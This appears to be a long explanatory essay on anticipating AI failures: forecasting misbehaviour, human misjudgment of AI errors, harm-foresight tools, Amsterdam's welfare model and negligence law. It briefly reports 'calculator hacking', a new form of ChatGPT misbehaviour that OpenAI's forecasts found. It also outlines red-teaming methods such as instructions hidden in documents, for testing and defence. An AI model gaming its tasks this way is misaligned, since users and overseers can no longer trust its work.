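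OpenAI does not expect replays to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At a million messages a day, a failure at that rate would still happen five times a day. Old conversations also cannot contain requests that people will make only once a new model can handle them. Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection from 2023 and 2024 instead, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is good enough for a rough independent check.

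### Why people misjudge where AI will fail

People have to decide what to test, and they have poor intuitions about where AI will fail. A language model that solves a difficult equation may still get simple arithmetic wrong, even though it would be reasonable to trust a colleague who solved the same equation to do the arithmetic.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people using a model's answer to one question to judge whether it could answer another. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and then revised their estimate. In one case, people who saw the model Llama 2 work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do a basic sum, which it then got wrong.

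The researchers trained a small model to imitate these revisions and used it to simulate people deciding when to rely on each of eight language models. GPT-4, the most capable, came first when people relied on a model whenever they thought it more likely to be right than wrong. It came last when mistakes were so serious that people required 99% confidence, because its good answers made them too confident about its other answers. But the scores in that setting ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, so it is safer to conclude that GPT-4's extra ability didn't help there than that it did harm.

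*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that ChatGPT's success on 414 school mathematics problems was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still expected it to do worse on harder problems, though their expectations fell only about half as steeply with difficulty as their expectations of a human did.

This habit can produce too little trust as well as too much. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot. Some were understandable mistakes, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the question was which one to buy. Others were bizarre, such as advice on baby food in response to the same question. Of the parents who saw bizarre answers, 39% later chose a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others, although both kinds of answer were equally useless and the chatbot was usually helpful.

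*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 Americans saw an AI tool make mistakes on either easy or hard diagrams, then said how much they would pay to use it. Those who had seen it fail on easy diagrams offered 23 cents on average and the others 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of mistakes mattered more. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind strange errors if the pattern is easy to learn, as it was here. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) points out that people can often predict which pictures will confuse an image classifier, since blur and bad light make pictures hard for people too.

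None of these experiments studied professional designers, who know more about AI than the average participant. But a designer who skips the easy questions because a new chatbot answered a few difficult ones well is making the same inference. Formal methods for anticipating harm exist partly to keep designers from relying on it.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that no amount of foresight could prevent certain accidents. He wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) partly in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, the operators could not work out what was happening inside the reactor, and part of its core melted.

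Perrow's theory concerns systems whose parts interact in ways too complex for operators to follow and are tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. In such a system, small faults will eventually combine in a way that nobody planned for. Perrow called the result a normal accident because it follows from how the system is built. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) applies the theory to AI and argues that giving AI a larger role makes systems harder to understand and normal accidents more common.

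An AI agent that can read email, edit files and make payments fits normal accident theory fairly well. It acts within seconds, and the person who connected the tools may not know how they affect one another. A hiring tool fits badly, because the employer has days or weeks to check a score before sending a rejection. The American hospital software that predicted cost instead of need fits even less well. Its failure came from one questionable choice by the developers rather than a combination of faults, and the effects were present from the first day. The theory therefore explains little about discriminatory failures, most of which happen slowly and are visible to anyone who has the data.

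Perrow thought some disasters were not normal accidents. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that he blamed serious management failures for the Bhopal gas leak, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl explosion. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) offers another reading even of Three Mile Island, emphasising the years of minor faults before the meltdown, which staff had handled with improvised fixes until these became standard practice. Managers could have noticed that habit without predicting the stuck valve. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) describes research on organisations that run dangerous technology yet avoid accidents, partly through a constant preoccupation with failure.

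The opposing view is that most AI failures are repeats of known kinds, so designers could prevent them by studying earlier cases. The AI Incident Database records such repeats as "variants". *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) presents a new catalogue meant to stop AI agents from repeating one another's failures. Across the four model releases that Williams and colleagues studied, the only significant new form of misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT conversations was calculator hacking.

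Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of failures that are repeats. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still "nascent". Any figure would also depend on how broadly the analysts defined each kind of failure. When a delivery robot hit a Chicago bus shelter, the crash was an old problem if defined as a robot failing to detect an obstacle, but a less familiar one if defined as three different sensors all missing a clean pane of glass. A similar failure followed two days later.

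The two views conflict less than they appear to, because Perrow's argument is mostly about particular accidents, while the view that failures repeat is about kinds of failure. Nobody could have predicted which shelter a robot would hit, or when, but a designer could have asked what happens when an obstacle is transparent. For ordinary products, the view that failures repeat is more useful and has better evidence. A company that calls a failure unforeseeable should at least have to explain why that kind of failure was new, whatever the law requires.

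### How hindsight distorts the question

Judgements about what designers should have foreseen come after the failure, when everyone knows what happened. In three experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who learned that an outcome had occurred tended to see it as having been relatively inevitable. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2005), a summary on the patient safety website PSNet, calls this tendency "creeping determinism". The strength of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to repeat the work, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures.

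The view that failures repeat looks stronger in hindsight than it is. After the Glendale graduation, it seems obvious that the names could stop matching the students. Beforehand, that would have been one worry on a long list, probably below mispronounced names. A critic can search a catalogue of more than 1,800 incidents for one that resembles the latest failure, but the designers had to decide which of those incidents mattered without knowing what would go wrong.

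Hindsight makes Perrow's view more persuasive too. An accident that seems bound to have happened looks like proof that such accidents are inevitable, and people rarely compare it with the complex systems that have run for years without one.

A partial remedy is to record predictions before the results are known. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the real rates, so they could not later leave out the one that was wrong by a factor of 21. Their evidence that replays can reveal new kinds of failure is weaker. They report that an automated search of the replays would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released, but they ran that search after learning what GPT-5.1 had done.

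## What design teams do to foresee failures, and how well it works

Design teams may miss a failure because nobody thinks of it, or because nobody has the time or a good reason to look for it. In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) think the first is often the cause. They took the phrase "failures of imagination" from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who used it for forecasts that are too simple for the future they describe.

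Boyarskaya and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, and their evidence is thin. They read 35 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that had just begun to require a statement of each paper's possible harms. Many statements left out the people most likely to suffer, or described harm as something that happens only in wars and disasters. One team wrote that a failure of its method would confuse engineers but "will not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences". However, researchers have a reason to play down the dangers of a paper they want to publish, so they may have imagined more harms than they wrote down. Boyarskaya and colleagues noticed that some of the statements read like a sales pitch.

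### Not imagining, or not looking

Interviews with people who assess the social and ethical risks of AI systems suggest that many companies give them little support. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 of these people at six companies. Product teams were rewarded for launching products, and an ethics analyst said that the work "can inhibit the bottom line and a product launch". Some ethics reviews were optional. A research manager described having a month to build a set of test prompts. People who found a problem often had no power to make anyone fix it.

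Later interview studies had similar findings. In *Organization Matters* (2025), professional testers of generative AI described companies that accept that a harm is real but remove only the worst examples. One joked that the aim was to be "the second least" compliant company in AI safety. Four interviewees in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) said they had little incentive to measure harms such as stereotyping. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of such work published between 2019 and August 2025. They conclude that companies have become more aware of these risks and handle them more professionally, but that staff still lack training and support.

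Interviews probably exaggerate the importance of incentives, though, because ethics specialists can describe a manager ignoring their advice but not a harm they never thought of. Some of the people Rismani and colleagues interviewed did worry about missing harms. One asked how to find risks "that I just am currently unaware of", and another feared that an American team would misjudge a product used worldwide.

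Repeated failures help test the two explanations, because a team doesn't need imagination to foresee something that has already happened. Google's software labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, and Facebook's labelled Black men as primates six years later. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) attributes such repeats mainly to developers not knowing about the earlier failures. That is hard to believe in this case, since the Google failure was notorious. It seems more likely that people at Facebook knew about it but nobody had the job of checking Facebook's software for the same error.

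The explanations call for different remedies. A team that lacks ideas needs help thinking of harms, but a team under pressure to launch may ignore a longer list of them. Most of the methods that researchers have developed and tested are meant to help teams think of harms.

### Learning from past incidents

The simplest method is to read about past failures. Feffer and colleagues tried it in an 80-minute university class. Each student browsed ten entries in the AI Incident Database, picked one, and noted who was responsible, who was harmed and what happened afterwards. Teams of four then searched the news for an incident missing from the database and submitted a report on it. The students left with a stronger sense of how common and serious AI harms are. Feffer and colleagues did not test whether the students became better at predicting a new system's failures.

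*BLIP* (2024) presents a searchable catalogue of the undesirable effects of technology, which software compiles from online articles. Computer scientists who used it thought of more effects, and more varied ones, than when they relied on memory or an ordinary web search. In a second study, six researchers each found several effects relevant to their own projects, in under 15 minutes on average.

Past cases can also help a team decide whether to build something at all. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) used 774 examples of AI, including 261 cases of harm, to make seven charts for judging an idea before anyone writes code. The charts compare how well a system must perform to be useful and safe with how well it is likely to perform. For example, a voicemail transcript is useful even with several wrong words, but a court transcript is not. Saxena and colleagues have so far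 tried the charts on only six case studies.

A catalogue with thousands of entries creates a new problem, which is finding the few that matter. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, built a system to do this, using 2,034 incidents from the AIAAIC collection and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products. It works in three steps:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reads a description of the new product and sorts it by eight features, such as its technology, field and intended users.
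2. A ranking program scores every incident by how many of these features it shares with the product and how similar the descriptions are, then shows the top five.
3. A language model writes a scenario in which something similar happens to the new product, and suggests precautions.

Tang and colleagues compared RiskLens's suggestions with those of a simpler program that matched only the wording of the descriptions. For an email marketing tool, RiskLens suggested an incident in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while the simpler program suggested one in which Amazon's Alexa proposed a dangerous physical challenge. Across 50 products, RiskLens won 212 of 246 comparisons, or 86.2%.

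GPT-4o judged those comparisons and had also produced the relevance scores used to train the ranking program, so it was likely to prefer suggestions that matched its earlier scores. One of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs, with a second checking, and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. A check by people who had not built the system would be more reassuring.

Tang and colleagues also report a test on a "twenty-month future holdout", using 150 products added after the program's training data ended. GPT-4o preferred RiskLens's suggestions for 85.3% of them. This shows that the program still works on newer products, but not that any of those products later failed in the way the suggested incidents would lead a team to expect.

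RiskLens's effect on users is also uncertain. Twenty-one people, mostly graduate students and researchers, diagrammed a plan for assessing a product's risks, used RiskLens, and then revised the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities they were asked about. The study had no control group, and most people who spend an hour or more on a plan will think it has improved.

### Listing who could be hurt, and how

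Other tools start from the people a system affects. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, use a grid with a row for each kind of person and a column for each kind of mistake. A language model suggests the rows, and the team chooses the columns. For the hypothetical hiring tool, part of the completed grid might look like this:

| | Tool wrongly rejects an applicant | Tool wrongly selects an applicant |
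|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Loses a job she could have done well | Leaves a secure job for one she can't do |
| Hiring manager | Misses a good colleague | Spends months correcting bad work |
| Applicant's family | Has less money | Moves to a new city for nothing |

AHA! turns each cell of the grid into a short second-person story, such as one in which you are an applicant and the system has wrongly judged you unqualified. Paid online workers and a language model then fill in the cell by describing what happens next. The grid makes a team consider people they might otherwise forget, such as the applicant's family, who never use the system.

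Buçinca and colleagues tried this on five uses of AI, including hiring, lending and diagnosing disease. AHA! collected 4,113 descriptions of harm from 98 online workers and GPT-3, an early language model. The workers and the model together produced a more varied set than either did alone. Nine specialists in responsible AI reviewed the results and found harms they believed they would have missed.

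The specialists also warned that AHA! shifts the work from thinking of harms to reviewing them. It produced more than 800 descriptions per use. At a minute each, one person would need nearly 14 hours to read them, which is a burden for a team that already lacks time.

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) designed *Farsight* to help developers foresee harms during work they were already doing. Many people now build AI applications just by writing instructions for a language model. While they write, Farsight displays a warning symbol, news reports of similar incidents from the AI Incident Database, and a list of possible uses and harms written by a language model. Users can also open and edit a diagram that branches from uses to the people affected and then to the harms they might suffer.

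The researchers tested Farsight on 42 people at Google. Each participant had ten minutes to list the possible harms of a tool that shortens emails. They then used one of three aids to consider a different application, and finally had ten minutes to list the harms of a tool that summarises articles, this time without help. Fourteen people used each aid:

| Aid | Average change in number of harms listed without help |
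|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Simpler version of Farsight | +3.00 |
| Written guide based on existing materials | −0.14 |

Seven raters, including four of the study's authors, then judged the likelihood and severity of each harm without knowing which aid the participant had used. None of the aids significantly changed the average likelihood or severity.

This result is better than it sounds, because a team that goes from five harms to eight with the same average severity has found three more harms about as serious as the others. But a team mainly needs to find the one or two harms that would be disastrous, and average severity is a poor guide to whether it did.

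The ratings were also very unreliable. Agreement between raters was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ratings that noisy could easily hide a real improvement or decline. A team would probably also struggle to decide which harms to deal with first, since even specialists rarely agreed.

Farsight's studies suggest that teams miss harms partly because nobody asks about them. In an earlier design study with ten Google employees, none of the six without expertise in responsible AI said that they usually considered harms when writing instructions for a model. People in the main study, however, could list harms without help when asked. Imagination also mattered, because most participants started from technical faults before using an aid, and more of them started from who would use the tool and what for afterwards.

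### Hazard analysis

For decades, engineers in aviation and nuclear power have used formal methods to look for hazards. In one of these, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team divides a system into its functions and works out how each could go wrong. The team scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 on how severe its effects would be, how likely it is, and how hard it would be to catch in time. They multiply the three scores to get a priority number and deal with the highest numbers first. Rismani and colleagues print the detection scale in reverse, which must be a mistake, because it would give priority to the failures that are easiest to catch.

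A college planning to use an AI voice at graduation might produce this table, in which all the scores are invented:

| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of catching it | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice mispronounces a name | 4 | 8 | 3 | 96 |
| Names stop matching the students | 8 | 2 | 7 | 112 |
| Loudspeakers stop working | 6 | 2 | 1 | 12 |

Mismatched names rank highest because a short rehearsal with ten students might not reveal the problem. The college might respond by rehearsing with three hundred cards, some of them out of order. But the ranking depends on guesses. If someone scores the likelihood of a mismatch as 1 instead of 2, its priority number falls to 56 and mispronounced names become the main concern.

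System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, looks for danger in how the parts of a system control one another, including the people. For the same ceremony, a team would work through four steps:

1. Name the loss to avoid, which is a graduate crossing the stage without hearing her own name.
2. Draw who or what controls each part, and what information they get back. The software tells the voice which name to read, the card scanner tells the software who is coming, and an operator can pause everything.
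3. Ask how each command could cause the loss. The voice could read the wrong name, skip a name, or read the right one too early or too late, and the operator could fail to pause it.
4. Work out how that might happen. For example, a student scans her card and then leaves the line to fix her gown, so the voice reads her name as the next student crosses, and every later name comes one student late. The operator doesn't notice because the control desk faces the audience.

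In this story the scanner, the software and the voice all work correctly, so a team that considered only broken parts could miss the danger. Putting the operator beside the stage would be a simple remedy. Nobody has established whether anything like this happened at Glendale.

STPA can also help a team foresee discrimination, because it makes the team ask what feedback it will get on the system's decisions. An employer learns how well the people it hired are doing, but never sees how the applicants it rejected would have done. Its normal work therefore won't reveal whether a hiring tool wrongly rejects more women than men, and the team would have to arrange a separate check.

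There is little evidence on how well either method works for AI. Rismani and colleagues explained each one to their interviewees in about five minutes, using a car tyre and a surgical technique as examples, and discussed it for ten. The interviewees thought the methods could give their work more structure but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. None of them carried out a full analysis. Rismani and colleagues also cite an earlier study, based on interviews with eight practitioners, which concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily handle machine learning.

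### Asking people to break the system

A team can also use red teaming, in which people who did not build the system try to make it fail. Before release, the testers get access to the system and a list of things it should never do. They try to make it do those things using methods such as odd requests, false premises or instructions hidden in a document. They report what worked to the developers, who change the system, and then the testers try again.

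Outsiders don't share the developers' assumptions about how people will use the product, but they have assumptions of their own. Some interviewees in *Organization Matters* reported that women on red teams were more alert to unfair treatment and that male colleagues sometimes dismissed their concerns. The work can also be distressing, especially when it involves violent or degrading images of a tester's own group. One tester compared a session to a two-hour psychological experiment.

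Red teaming works better for absurd failures than for discriminatory ones. One screenshot can prove that a chatbot recommended eating rocks, but finding bias in a hiring tool takes a planned comparison across many applicants.

### Nobody has checked the forecasts

These evaluations counted harms, asked users for their opinions, or had someone judge whether a predicted harm was plausible. None compared the predictions with failures that later occurred. A harm judged plausible may never happen, and people may not write down a real one, such as an AI system recommending glue in pizza sauce, because it sounds too silly.

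In a proper test, researchers would give a foresight tool to half of a few hundred teams, chosen at random, and collect every team's predictions before launch. Two years later, people who did not know which teams had used the tool would compare the predictions with what went wrong. Finding out what went wrong would be the hard part, because public catalogues miss most failures. Companies would have to share the complaints they received and their test results. Few researchers attempt anything this demanding, and only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed used controlled experiments.

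### Biased programmers or biased data

Many people hope that more diverse teams will build fairer systems. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) describes a relevant experiment in which about 400 programmers each built a system to predict people's scores on a mathematics test from the kind of facts found in a job application. Most of the programmers were on a university machine learning course, and the rest were freelancers. Each system then made predictions for 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew.

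The researchers randomly assigned the programmers to four groups. One group got training data from a representative sample. The other three got data that left people out in realistic ways, much as an employer has performance records only for the people it hired. One of these three got nothing else, another also got a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and the third got the reminder plus a short, plain guide to correcting the problem.

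Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the programmers' behaviour, because those with good data worked longer and responded more to rewards. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Programmers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most didn't follow it, and the group that received it built worse systems than the group that got only the reminder.

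Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or people with low scores on a test of unconscious bias wrote less biased code. But two men's systems were more likely to make the same mistakes than a man's and a woman's, so averaging the predictions of a mixed pair gave better results. For example, averaging two systems that are each typically wrong by 10 points reduces the typical error to about 7 if their errors are unrelated, but leaves it at 10 if they always make the same errors.

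The argument for mixed teams is therefore that their members make different mistakes, not that some members are less biased. A company can benefit only if it combines their work, so hiring one woman to build the whole system alone would not help.

Only about 5% of the programmers in the experiment were Black or Latino, so it provides little evidence about those groups. The researchers also chose the task and didn't ask anyone to think of possible harms. Even if the code women write is no less biased, they may well notice more unfair treatment when they test a product, as the interviews with red teamers suggest.

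### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department put many of these precautions into practice. It began designing Smart Check in 2019, as the national scandal over childcare benefit was coming to light. When someone applied for welfare, a caseworker decided whether the application looked suspicious enough to investigate. Investigators could demand bank records or visit applicants at home, and more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped software would choose better, so that investigators could look into fewer people and find more real errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

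The city chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. The city also tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists assessments of privacy and human rights, along with training to stop staff from trusting the model too much. After the model flagged an application, one employee would check the flag, another would investigate and a third would decide.

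The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included people on welfare, persuaded the city to drop some of the facts it had planned to use, including age, but in March 2022 still called for the whole project to end. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate.

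The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. The city tested it on recent applications and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists that later obtained the model and its results, calculated these figures for the first version:

| | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
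| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people whose applications were in order | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city had decided to judge fairness by the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, people without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The last row shows the opposite disparity for citizenship, because a flag on a Dutch citizen was more often a mistake.

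The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to Western applicants whose applications had problems and to non-Western applicants whose applications were in order, and less weight to the rest. This nearly removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but it did not help men, and it widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else. In the city's tests, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

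Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that balancing the results for migrants as a whole would not guarantee fair treatment of subgroups such as migrant women, and that biases against these subgroups would be hard to find.

The live trial covered nearly 1,600 applications in mid-2023, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports or April to July according to the city's register. This time, a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model was meant to flag fewer people than caseworkers had, but it flagged more, and it was no better at finding applications with real problems. Its bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens more likely than others.

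Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to the training data. More than half of the past cases in it had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The model therefore greatly overestimated how often people warranted investigation, and the city could have corrected for this by raising the threshold for flagging someone.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the model had assessed equal numbers of women and men and wrongly flagged 160 people, a 22% gap would mean 88 women and 72 men. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. If the model had wrongly flagged 500 people, a 22% gap would be unlikely to arise by chance.

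The project team wanted about another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a system with so much bias. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It then went back to relying on caseworkers, whose bias against women and Dutch citizens it had measured but not corrected. The register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as fairer and more effective than staff.

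The pilot mainly shows that careful piloting works. The city decided in advance to test whether the model was fair and whether it beat caseworkers, and it stopped when the model failed both tests. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested its welfare model for bias against vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

Both the city and its critics foresaw that the model might discriminate, which is why the city measured bias. Despite its precautions, the city could not predict which groups the corrected model would treat worse until it ran the model on new applicants. A lack of imagination or incentive does not explain this, because the city had thought of the problem and spent years trying to prevent it.

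But the city could have repeated its first test with the corrected model on new applications. In that test, experts had rechecked flagged applications without any consequences for the applicants. Repeating it would have taken a few more months of staff time and would probably have revealed the extra flags before anyone was needlessly investigated because of them.

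## When the law treats a failure as foreseeable

A company whose AI system injures someone may argue that nobody could have foreseen the injury. In American negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they carelessly cause, that can be a complete defence. Its success depends heavily on how the court describes what went wrong.

### Duty, breach and proximate cause

An injured person has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused the injury. They also have to prove proximate cause, which means that the link between breach and injury is close enough to justify liability. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) explains that American courts consider foreseeability when they decide duty, breach and proximate cause.

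A judge decides whether there was a duty. In *Palsgraf*, a 1928 New York case, a railway guard accidentally made a passenger drop a package of fireworks, and the explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. The court held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have expected the guard's act to endanger her. A dissenting judge thought that everyone owes a duty of care to everyone else, and that a jury should decide whether the harm was too remote. States still disagree about the role of foreseeability. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider it when deciding duty, while New York courts look closely at the facts of each case.

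A jury usually decides whether the defendant breached the duty, given how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm was. One common test, from Judge Learned Hand, treats a defendant as careless if:

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

If a $50,000 test would have prevented a 1% chance of a $10 million injury, the expected harm is $100,000, and skipping the test looks careless. The exact injury doesn't have to be foreseeable. In Abungu's example, two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally careless. The jury is supposed to consider only what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, which hindsight makes difficult.

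To decide proximate cause, the jury asks whether the injury was of the same general kind as the foreseeable risk. A claim can fail here if the type of injury, the victim or the chain of events was too unexpected. But courts sometimes interpret foreseeability broadly. In 1938, a New York court found a bystander's death foreseeable after a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell while people were removing the taxi. AI agents will make foreseeability harder to judge because they create long, branching and partly hidden chains of events, which *Acting with AI* (2026) predicts courts will struggle to follow.

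### One death, described three ways

Abungu imagines a hospital that lets an AI agent schedule operations. The agent gives an urgent heart patient too low a priority, and the patient dies. Here are three true descriptions of what happened:

| Description | Could a careful developer have expected it? |
|---|---|
| A mistake by the agent harmed a patient | Almost certainly |
| The agent gave an urgent patient too low a priority | Yes, since setting priorities is its job |
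| The agent's planning method interacted with this hospital's data in an unusual way and moved one heart patient down the list | Probably not |

The patient's family will prefer the broadest description and the developer the most detailed one. In a state like New York, a judge could accept the detailed description when deciding duty and end the case before a jury hears it. Iowa courts presume a duty but allow exceptions on public policy grounds, so the developer might argue there that AI benefits hospitals too much to justify such an open-ended obligation. If the case reaches a jury, the developer can use the detailed description again to dispute proximate cause.

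No accident is foreseeable if the description is detailed enough, including accidents that involve no AI.

### Why scholars favour the broad description

Several legal scholars want courts to describe AI harms broadly, though they disagree about why. Abungu's argument has four steps:

1. Developers choose complex neural networks over simpler models that people can follow, because the complex ones perform better. They also choose how much an agent may do without asking anyone.
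2. These choices make the agent's mistakes hard to explain or predict.
3. Developers should not escape liability because of unpredictability that they created for their own benefit.
4. Courts should therefore relax the foreseeability test where it most unfairly blocks injured people, which Abungu thinks is at the duty stage.

Under this proposal, the developer of a highly autonomous agent would owe a duty to anyone who suffers personal injury because of the agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). The family in the hospital case would not have to show that anyone could have predicted the scheduling error to establish that the developer owed them a duty. A jury would still decide whether the developer had been careless.

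The first step is only partly right. The developer could have made the agent ask a person before it moved an operation. But the simpler models that Abungu suggests, such as decision trees, cannot do most of what a language model does, so for many products the only transparent option is not to build them. Abungu answers that a whole industry's normal practice can still be careless, which is true but doesn't show that a workable alternative existed.

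In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that ordinary people are bad at predicting how AI will fail. Makers could learn how a system behaves by testing it thoroughly, but Rane says they have little incentive to do so or to publish the results. Rane therefore wants courts to presume that AI is less predictable than people and unfit for decisions that could seriously harm someone. A maker could overturn these presumptions with evidence, such as published results from independent tests on realistic cases.

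Rane applies this to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk. Suppose the car had trouble only with red-headed jaywalkers, because its training data contained none. It would be ridiculous to excuse the company because nobody had foreseen that particular weakness. Rane would make the company show what it tested.

Under ordinary negligence law, a company that looks for a danger and finds it can no longer claim the danger was unforeseeable, so it may prefer not to look. Rane's presumptions would correct this incentive by penalizing ignorance.

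However, Rane overstates some of the evidence. Rane claims that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish no tests of how their systems could go wrong, but OpenAI has published forecasts of its models' misbehaviour and how far off those forecasts were. Rane also cites a 2025 case in which Tesla argued that the driver should have prevented a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system. The jury found Tesla liable but put two thirds of the blame on the driver.

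Maarten Herbosch and Gabriel Weil, two other legal scholars, rely less on new theories of responsibility. According to Abungu, both think it is enough that the general category of harm was foreseeable, even if the way it came about was not. Negligence law has never required anyone to foresee an accident in detail, and AI developers know that their systems make mistakes, so a surprising mistake should not excuse them.

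Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, would also hold organisations that use AI responsible in proportion to what they know. Developers would have to explain a system's limits clearly, an idea close to the "duty to educate" that Herbosch finds in *An Education Theory of Fault For Autonomous Systems* (Smart, Grimm and Hartzog, 2021). If the hospital had known that its agent often misjudged heart patients and still let it work unsupervised, the hospital would bear much of the blame.

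System safety, the approach behind the STPA method of hazard analysis, offers another way to describe the harm. Fraser and Suzor (2025) argue in *Locating fault for AI harms* that the hazard is a set of technical and social conditions rather than one strange output. In the hospital, the hazard would be an agent that can move operations without approval, in a department where nobody checks the list. Both the developer and the hospital could foresee that somebody would eventually get hurt under those conditions, whatever caused the error. This description seems the most useful for a court because it also points to what each of them should have done.

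### Would liability have any limit?

In *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around*, Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020) think that some AI failures are unforeseeable in the legal sense. They argue that even strict liability, which doesn't require carelessness, assumes a danger that somebody could recognise and control. If courts stretch the idea of foreseeability unpredictably, companies cannot calculate their risks and may not invest. They propose instead a fund, paid for at least partly by the AI industry, to compensate victims who could not win in court.

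Two of their examples are now textbook failures: a system that learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them, and one that mistook a school bus for an ostrich after someone made invisible changes to the picture. A developer in 2026 could hardly call either kind of failure a surprise. More failures become foreseeable as people publish them, so each new entry in an incident catalogue makes the next similar failure harder to excuse.

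Another objection is that holding people responsible for unforeseeable harm is unfair and won't make them more careful, since they can't guard against it. Abungu replies that the proposal keeps foreseeability at the breach and proximate cause stages. It might also encourage general precautions, such as more transparent designs, that don't require predicting the exact accident.

The economic objection is stronger. Herbosch's *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025) raises the concern that AI may benefit many people who never pay for it. Suppose driving software prevents $10 million worth of accidents, causes $2 million worth of new ones, and earns its maker $1 million. If the maker had to pay for all the new accidents, it would withdraw the software, even though the public was better off with it. But leaving the cost with the victims doesn't solve the problem,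 because a cyclist hit by the car could not have chosen safer software. Herbosch suggests spreading some of the cost across society, for example through insurance or subsidies.

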